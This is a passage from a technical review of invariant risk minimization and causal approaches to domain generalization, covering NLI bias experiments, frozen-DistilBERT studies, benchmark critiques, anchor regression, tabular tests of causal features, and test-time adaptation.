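*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, raises the more basic objection that, apart from Coloured MNIST, the DomainBed datasets have no deliberate correlation between environment and label that reverses at test. The satellite images of land use in WILDS have different label proportions in Africa and elsewhere, but the main difference between the training and test images is that the test images are several years newer. Poor results on such data are evidence against IRM as a general remedy for changed conditions, but they provide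 little evidence about whether it removes an unstable correlation that the training environments reveal.

### Building environments from a known bias

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. They used three increasingly realistic settings, each with two training environments that differed in the strength of a known bias.

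In the simplest setting, each "sentence" was a single letter, and the correct answer depended on whether the two letters matched. An extra letter correctly indicated the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Because some labels were randomly wrong, a classifier that compared the two letters could reach only about 75% accuracy, so the extra letter predicted the training labels better.

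Next they added an artificial word to real sentence pairs from SNLI. The word indicated the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Finally, they used biases already present in the data. In SNLI the second sentence alone often suggests the label, as when a negation suggests a contradiction. In MNLI, a similar dataset, words shared by the two sentences suggest that the second follows from the first.

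A natural bias cannot be switched off, so the researchers trained a separate model that could use only the biased feature. They grouped the examples by whether this model's prediction was correct with high confidence, incorrect with high confidence, or made with low confidence. They then sampled from these groups to create two environments, in which the bias pointed to the correct label in 70% and 90% of the biased examples.

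| Test data | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, clue always wrong | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Added word, right 80% of the time | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| Added word, right 33% of the time | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Added word, always wrong | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Second sentence suggests the right label | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| Second sentence suggests a wrong label | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Shared words suggest the right label | 96.7 | 95.4 |
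| Shared words suggest a wrong label | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent, except in the last two rows, which give an average F1 score. IRM's large advantage in the letter task shrank to a few points on real sentences. One reason is that the sentences themselves predicted the label better than the added word did, so ERM had less accuracy to lose. A BERT model trained without the added words was right about 89% of the time. Another reason is that IRM only partly removed the model's reliance on the added word. On test data where the word always indicated the wrong label, the IRM model still did 5.4 points worse than the model trained without the word.

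IRM gained 2.5 and 1.5 points on the two natural biases, about as much as results varied between runs. Some of the remaining difficulty in SNLI comes from annotator disagreement rather than bias. Only three of five annotators supported the label in 31% of the examples where the second sentence suggested a wrong label, compared with 11% where it suggested the right one.

The gains also did not carry over to test sets that other researchers built. On HANS, whose sentence pairs share many words but often differ in meaning, IRM and ERM were both nearly always wrong when the second sentence did not follow from the first, and IRM was slightly worse. On SNLI pairs with a rewritten first sentence, IRM scored 59.2% and ERM 58.6%.

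Dranker and colleagues used a penalty weight of 1 for the first pass through the data and 10,000 afterwards, and decided when to stop training using validation data that resembled the training environments. Because they did not choose their settings using data with the bias reversed, their small gains are more trustworthy than a larger gain tuned on such data. All the environments in their experiments came from varying the strength of a bias, although Grunenwald and colleagues describe the study as also testing text genres as environments.

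### Three sources of correlation, one frozen network

Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT, so that it always gave the same 768 features for a text, and trained only a linear classifier on those features. Any difference between ERM and IRM therefore comes from the training objective. They tested both on the three kinds of correlation described at the start, using reviews, news articles and film descriptions.

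The table shows how many percentage points IRM gained over ERM when the correlation was reversed, then how many it lost when the correlation was the same as in training.

| Source | Helpfulness of reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | +13.7, −3.6 | +45.5, −11.7 | +6.9, −2.2 |
| Selection | +17.7, −5.5 | +8.0, −4.5 | +49.2, −7.8 |
| Produced by the label | +55.5, −5.6 | +38.1, −4.1 | +58.1, −2.2 |

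In all nine cases, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training when the correlation was reversed and less accurate when it was not. Its accuracy after the reversal ranged from 63.8% to 83.6%. IRM also worked on the film task, which is anticausal (the label causes the text), although only with class proportions held constant.

The way the penalty weight was chosen weakens the comparison somewhat. Grunenwald and colleagues tried λ = 50, 75, 100 and 125, and chose 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on data with the correlation reversed. They do not describe using a separate set of reversed data to make this choice. The effect is probably small where IRM's lead is large. On the reviews with inserted words and 20% of labels flipped, IRM's accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 67.8% across the four weights, compared with 11.2% for ERM.

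A more serious problem is that in their appendix's search for λ, ERM beat IRM at every value tested, in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise for the common-cause design. This conflicts with the main results, where IRM won by 6.9 to 45.5 points, and Grunenwald and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their evidence on selection and on features produced by the label is more consistent.

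### Biographies and actors' names

The same group then studied a correlation that was already present in the data. In a collection of 397,000 short biographies, some professions are mostly male and others mostly female, and names and pronouns reveal the person's gender. The group built ten two-way classification tasks, such as telling physicians from nurses. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the usual gender of the profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test set.

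Mean accuracy was 43.35% for ERM and 78.78% for IRM, and IRM was more accurate in all ten tasks. The gain was larger for the five pairs of similar professions (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five dissimilar pairs (from 58.4% to 85.3%). This is probably because biographies from dissimilar professions, such as DJ and nurse, differ in so many words that ERM relies less on gender.

These figures depend on several choices that favoured the gender cue. Grunenwald and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to make profession-specific words less reliable, and they set the strength of the correlation themselves. They also used a penalty weight of 1,000, ten times the earlier value, and did not say how they chose it. In a single run with six professions, ERM was still 70.6% accurate when the correlation was reversed, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the gender cue.

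Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. They tested three versions of each review: unchanged, with the matching name, and with the misleading name. Reliance on the names and overall accuracy changed in different ways.

| Accuracy, % | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Matching name | 87.0 | 72.6 |
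| Misleading name | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All three together | 73.9 | 70.4 |

ERM did better overall than IRM with the stronger penalty, because ERM's gains from matching names offset its losses from misleading ones. However, IRM narrowed the gap between the best and worst conditions from 29.6 points to 5.5, which the last row does not show. With the weaker penalty, λ = 10, IRM did slightly better than ERM overall but reduced the reliance on names less than it did with the stronger penalty.

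A low average measure of reliance can also mislead, because opposite effects partly cancel in the average. At λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive reviews by 5.1. For positive reviews, the penalty had reversed the name's influence rather than removed it.

### Conditions for a gain

In these text experiments, IRM helps when the training environments differ in the strength of the correlation that later changes. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the size of this difference. When there was none, IRM did no better than ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to begin discarding the unstable feature, and its accuracy when the correlation was reversed tended to rise as the difference grew.

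For IRM to help, the unstable feature must also predict the training labels well enough that ERM relies on it. On reviews with inserted words, flipping 25% of the training labels lowered ERM's accuracy from 41.2% to 6.1% when the correlation was reversed, while IRM's stayed at about 67%. On news articles without flipped labels, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM with λ = 100 only 73.3%. The original text of these articles predicted the topic so well that IRM's penalty lowered accuracy overall.

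Dranker and colleagues found similar limits with real sentences. IRM tended to beat ERM when the bias was strong and affected many examples, and the training set was large. Reducing any of these shrank or eliminated its advantage, and on smaller training sets some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports the same pattern on medical data. Invariance methods and related ones beat ERM significantly only when an artificially added correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than ERM trained on data without that correlation.

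The strength of the cues is one possible reason that Grunenwald's gains are much larger than Dranker's. Another is that Dranker and colleagues trained all of BERT's parameters, which makes overfitting the penalty much easier than with Grunenwald's linear classifier. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to fully trained language models.

### What a benchmark rewards

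Comparisons on standard image benchmarks have changed little since DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average PACS accuracies of 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM. The two methods were almost equal when the test images were photographs, but IRM was six points worse on sketches.

Whether such a result counts against IRM depends on how reliably the unstable features predict the label in the test environment. In the two-bit example, a classifier that follows shape is right 75% of the time. If colour is wrong 20% of the time at test, a classifier that follows colour is right 80% of the time, and a benchmark would rank it first. If colour is wrong 40% of the time, the colour classifier is right 60% of the time and would rank second.

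Researchers could therefore check the benchmark itself by training many networks that differ only in how often they follow colour, the unstable feature, and comparing their accuracy in the training environments with their accuracy at test. If colour is wrong less than 25% of the time at test, the networks with the highest training accuracy also have the highest test accuracy, and removing colour lowers both. If colour is wrong more often than that, networks with higher training accuracy have lower test accuracy, and removing colour raises test accuracy.

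A rising trend is a warning sign rather than proof, because a better network may also recognise shape more accurately, which improves accuracy in every environment. DomainBed shows some signs of such a trend. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* infers from the effect of the larger network that better accuracy on familiar data is a dominant factor in better accuracy on new environments. It suggests that the main influence for pre-trained networks is their original accuracy on ImageNet.

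Large pre-trained models add another problem because they may have been trained on images like those in the test sets. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) evaluated CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, on the standard benchmarks. CLIP did well without further training, and the supposedly different environments within each benchmark looked similar to one another. If CLIP's pre-training data included images like the test images, the test environment was not new to the model, and high accuracy would reflect that overlap, whatever method was used to adapt it.

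Harder tests exist for language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tried seven remedies, not including IRM, on malicious-prompt classifiers built from two large language models. None of the remedies closed the performance gap between datasets used in training and held-out datasets.

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark designed around unwanted correlations often do poorly on another. They judge that some of these benchmarks are not meaningful measures of a method's performance, and advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

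### Retraining only the final layer

In the experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, ERM and IRM used identical features from a frozen network, so ERM's failures came entirely from its final-layer weights. The features contained enough stable information for a linear classifier to do much better.

This suggests a simpler remedy for a known unwanted feature, which is to train the whole network by ERM, freeze everything except the final layer, and retrain that layer on data in which the feature is equally common in every class. If the frozen features include both shape and colour, this gives the shape predictor in the two-bit example, as does training on colour-reversed copies. For a two-class task with DistilBERT's features, retraining fits only 768 weights and a constant, so a small balanced dataset may be enough.

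Balancing the data requires knowing which feature is unwanted and finding examples of the rare combinations, such as sick patients without drains. IRM needs only a record of which environment each example came from, but the environments must differ in the right way and someone must choose λ. A balanced dataset, where one is available, avoids both difficulties.

Retraining the final layer cannot recover a stable feature that the network does not represent. Like reweighting, it also does not remove any correlation that remains in the balanced data.

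## When non-causal features improve prediction

An X-ray shows very little that could cause a pneumothorax. A classifier restricted to causes would have to rely on facts such as smoking history or a recent injury, and ignore the visible edge of the collapsed lung, which is an effect of the disease and the main evidence for it in the image. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make the same point about diagnosing any illness from its symptoms.

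The edge of the lung and the chest drain are both effects of the disease. The edge looks much the same in every hospital, but the drain's correlation with the disease is unstable. A classifier should keep stable effects like the edge. Whether it should keep unstable features is less clear, because they can also improve predictions as long as conditions do not change too much.

### When shifts are limited

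A predictor based on causes has the lowest worst-case risk if interventions can set the features to any value. Real changes are usually smaller. In the original two-bit example, suppose we know that colour is never wrong more than 30% of the time. The predictor with the lowest worst-case loss then outputs 0.75 when shape and colour are both 1, and 0.125 when shape is 1 and colour is −1. Its worst-case loss is 0.328, compared with 0.375 for the shape predictor. As with risk extrapolation, the shape predictor becomes best once the limit on colour's error rate reaches 50%.

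Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, build a limit of this kind into linear regression. An anchor A is a recorded variable that none of the other variables influences, such as the time period or the laboratory. Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the error of a predictor with coefficients b, and let r_A be the average error among examples with the same value of A. With all variables centred on zero, anchor regression solves

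minimise E[(r − r_A)²] + γ · E[r_A²] over b.

The first term measures errors within each environment, and the second measures how much the average error differs between environments. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and a larger γ penalises differences between environments more heavily. The solution approaches the causal coefficients as γ grows if A affects Y only through X, is unrelated to any hidden common cause, and changes X in enough different ways.

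Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, this objective equals the largest expected squared error under a limited set of shifts. The shifts must go in the directions in which the training environments already differ, and they can be up to √γ times as large as the typical difference in training.

In their example, H is an unobserved common cause and every noise term has variance 1:

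A = +1 or −1 with equal probability  
H = noise  
X = A + H + noise  
Y = X + 2H + noise

The causal coefficient of X is 1. Anchor regression gives b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2), which is 1.67 for least squares and 1.29 for γ = 5. The excess over 1 reflects the non-causal correlation that H creates. If a fixed shift t now replaces A, the expected squared error is

(b − 1)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1.

| Shift t | Least squares, b = 1.67 | Anchor regression, b = 1.29 | Causal, b = 1 |
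|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Least squares predicts better than the causal coefficient until the shift is twice as large as in training, and anchor regression with γ = 5 predicts better than the causal coefficient until the shift is about 3.5 times as large. We cannot learn the size of future shifts from the training data, so choosing γ requires outside knowledge.

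The causal coefficient protects only against shifts in X. A shift of t in the hidden cause H adds (3 − b)²t² to the error, which is 4t² for the causal coefficient and 1.78t² for least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the causal coefficient does worse than least squares no matter how large the shift in H is.

### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether causal features help under the shifts found in real datasets. They used 16 classification tasks on tables of named features, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Using published research and a doctor's advice, they sorted the features of each task into groups:

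- Causal features almost certainly affect the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the label or that may both affect it and be affected by it.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the label. Only five tasks had any.

For diabetes, they counted education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. This left 4 causal and 17 arguably causal features out of 25.

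They trained many kinds of model on each set of features, about 42,000 models in all, and chose settings by accuracy in the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and new ones, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features often did little more than predict the more common label. Accuracy fell no further in new environments with all the features than with causal features alone, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less.

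On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant answer in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in new environments. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks.

The differences varied widely in size. For diabetes, every set of features, and even a constant prediction, was roughly 82.5 to 83.5% accurate in the new environment. For income, accuracy ranged from about 60% to about 80%.

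Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues studied the same question in *When Shift Happens* (2025). The slides for a later version, *When Shifts Happen*, give accuracies for Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first in the training environments and then in new ones.

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 81.2 → 69.9 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 85.2 → 77.0 |
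| Neural network, ERM | 80.5 → 69.7 | 81.9 → 73.8 | 83.6 → 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 → 69.6 | 83.8 → 73.5 | 78.4 → 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 → 61.2 | 68.2 → 63.0 | 71.2 → 64.9 |
| V-REx | 54.4 → 56.6 | 62.3 → 63.5 | 59.7 → 63.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in new environments came from adding the arguably causal features, except with IRM. Adding the remaining features changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +1.9 points, and lowered it for three of the five methods. These results are good evidence against keeping only the few features that are certainly causes, but much weaker evidence that clearly non-causal features help.

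### Objections to the tests

Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost no subset clearly beat the full set. The exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and left out the skill that the question tests, which is almost certainly a cause of the label.

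Machlanski and colleagues looked at how much each feature's relation to the label changed between environments in three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. Many of the features whose relation changed most were in the causal group, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while the relation hardly changed for many non-causal features. They conclude that either some features were sorted into the wrong group or unobserved common causes had distorted the relations. A single cause, taken without the others, can also have an unstable relation to the label, which could also explain the result. Under any of these explanations, a feature's being in the causal group was a poor guide to whether its correlation was stable.

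They also ran a simulation with the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the "causal" feature, r stands for the "non-causal" ones, and s is 1 in training. Using all the features was better when s stayed at 1, and using x alone was better when s changed to −1. However, r appears in the equation that generates y, so in a structural causal model it would be a cause of y whose effect reverses. The simulation therefore shows the harm done by an unstable feature, whether or not it is a cause.

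Others object that the shifts in such tests are too mild. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks contain no shift that makes unstable correlations harmful, so ordinary training does well on them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a program to search widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with higher training accuracy did worse. Some of the groups it found contained over half the test set. Because the program searched for this pattern, the results show that average accuracy can hide failures, but not how often a user would encounter them.

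Nastl and Hardt accept that their results do not contradict the theory. They argue that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, and that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets on which these methods succeed. As a possible explanation, they suggest that if each environment is a positive reweighting of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features. It fails in the two-bit example, where every combination of shape, colour and label occurs in every environment, but the best classifier follows colour in training and does the opposite at test.

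Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden common causes whose distribution changes between environments. In their simulation, Y rises with X within each environment but falls with X in a regression on the pooled data. IRM, V-REx and group DRO produced similar errors. Adding a non-causal feature that carried information about the hidden cause improved predictions in new environments.

### Relearning an unstable feature without labels

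If colour is wrong 90% of the time at test, a classifier that knew this could do the opposite of what colour suggests and be right 90% of the time. The shape predictor is right only 75% of the time. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn’t Kill the Classifier*, show how to learn colour's new meaning from unlabelled test images, using the stable predictor's outputs in place of labels. For two classes, coded 0 and 1, their method works as follows:

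1. Train a predictor on the stable features, for example by IRM.
2. Give each test image a provisional label Ŷ, drawn at random with the probability that the stable predictor assigns.
3. Train a second classifier to predict Ŷ from the unstable features.
4. Correct its output for errors in the provisional labels.
5. Add the log-odds from the two classifiers and subtract the log-odds of the label's overall frequency.

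The correction in step 4 is

P(Y = 1 | colour) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | colour) + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the probabilities that the provisional label is right when the true label is 0 and 1. In the two-bit example, both are 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Among test images with colour 1, only 10% have label 1, and 40% get the provisional label 1. The formula turns this 0.4 into (0.4 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.1, which is correct. For an image with shape 1 and colour 1, step 5 then gives a probability of 0.25, also correct. The stable predictor only has to be better than chance, although a weak one makes the denominator small, so the method needs more images.

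The method requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label within each environment. If colour copied shape at test, it would predict the provisional labels so well that the formula would give 1.5, which the algorithm caps at 1. The algorithm would then assign the label a probability of 1, although the true probability is 0.75. The stable predictor's probabilities must also remain correct at test, which label shift can prevent.

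| Test accuracy, % | ERM | IRM | Stable features only | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two binary features | 9.9 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 89.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | 27.9 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 88.1 |
| PACS, average | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 81.2 |
| Tumours in tissue | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 90.3 |

The gains were large on data constructed to satisfy the independence condition. They were modest on PACS, where nobody knows whether the condition holds. On the tumour images, the adapted classifier only matched ERM.

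### Choosing features for each environment

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, also use unlabelled test data, but only to decide which features to use. Their main example has two causes, of which C1 is unobserved:

Y = C1 + C2 + noise  
X = C1 − C2 + noise

Suppose Y = C1 + C2 + N and X = C1 + M, where C1, C2, N and M are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. X does not cause Y, but it carries information about C1. A linear predictor that uses only C2 has an expected squared error of 2, and adding X lowers it to 1.5. If independent noise with mean 0 and variance v is then added to X, the error of the predictor that uses both rises to 1.5 + v/4, which is worse than using C2 alone when v exceeds 2.

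The extra noise also raises the variance of X, which we can measure without labels. The method makes use of such signs:

1. Fit one predictor on the pooled training data for each candidate set of features.
2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
3. Train a selector to choose the set with the lowest error from this summary.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled examples and use the chosen predictor, or a weighted average of several.

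The selector can learn to drop X only if some training environments disrupt the relation between X and C1. Extra noise in C1 raises the variance of X exactly as extra noise in X does, but it makes X more useful instead of less. No method of this kind can distinguish these two cases using unlabelled data.

Zuo and Wang tested the method on two regression tasks. In the first, they predicted hourly bike rentals from four weather measurements and treated each of 730 days as an environment. The method had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for both least squares and anchor regression, for which tuning always selected γ = 1. Invariant causal prediction selected no features and had an error of 47.4. A more flexible model, which adjusts every coefficient to the day's summary, had the lowest error, 30.4.

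The second task was to predict income in 51 US states and territories. Zuo and Wang's method had an error of 0.614 and least squares had 0.617, a small difference compared with the variation between groups of states. The flexible model did about as well, but its error rose to 1.18 with a simpler, fixed summary, mainly because its predictions for Alaska were very poor. Choosing among fixed predictors limits such failures, and Zuo and Wang's method still had an error of 0.615 with the same summary.

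### Reasons other than accuracy

A feature that improves predictions may still be the wrong one to use. Chest drains are a treatment for pneumothorax, so a classifier that detects drains finds patients whom doctors have already treated. It doesn't help a hospital find untreated cases, even if drains predict the disease equally well everywhere.

Non-causal features can mislead people who use predictions to choose actions. High blood pressure helps identify people with diabetes, but if it is only an effect of the disease, lowering it will not cure them. Acting on a prediction can also destroy the correlation behind it. In one well-known set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because they received more intensive care. A model trained on these records would correctly predict a low risk for these patients under existing care, but if a hospital sent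 them home because of that prediction, they would lose the care that kept their risk low. Nastl and Hardt say causal methods may be useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital.

Fairness can also justify giving up accuracy. Reddy and colleagues warn that a model that uses all the information available within each environment may exploit sensitive attributes, and that removing them may make its predictions less accurate. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) suggests that models with causal constraints may help address fairness because people can interpret them in terms of causal effects. But keeping only causal features would not by itself make a classifier fair. Nastl and Hardt's causal features for income include race, so a lender who objected to using race would have to exclude it for reasons other than causality.
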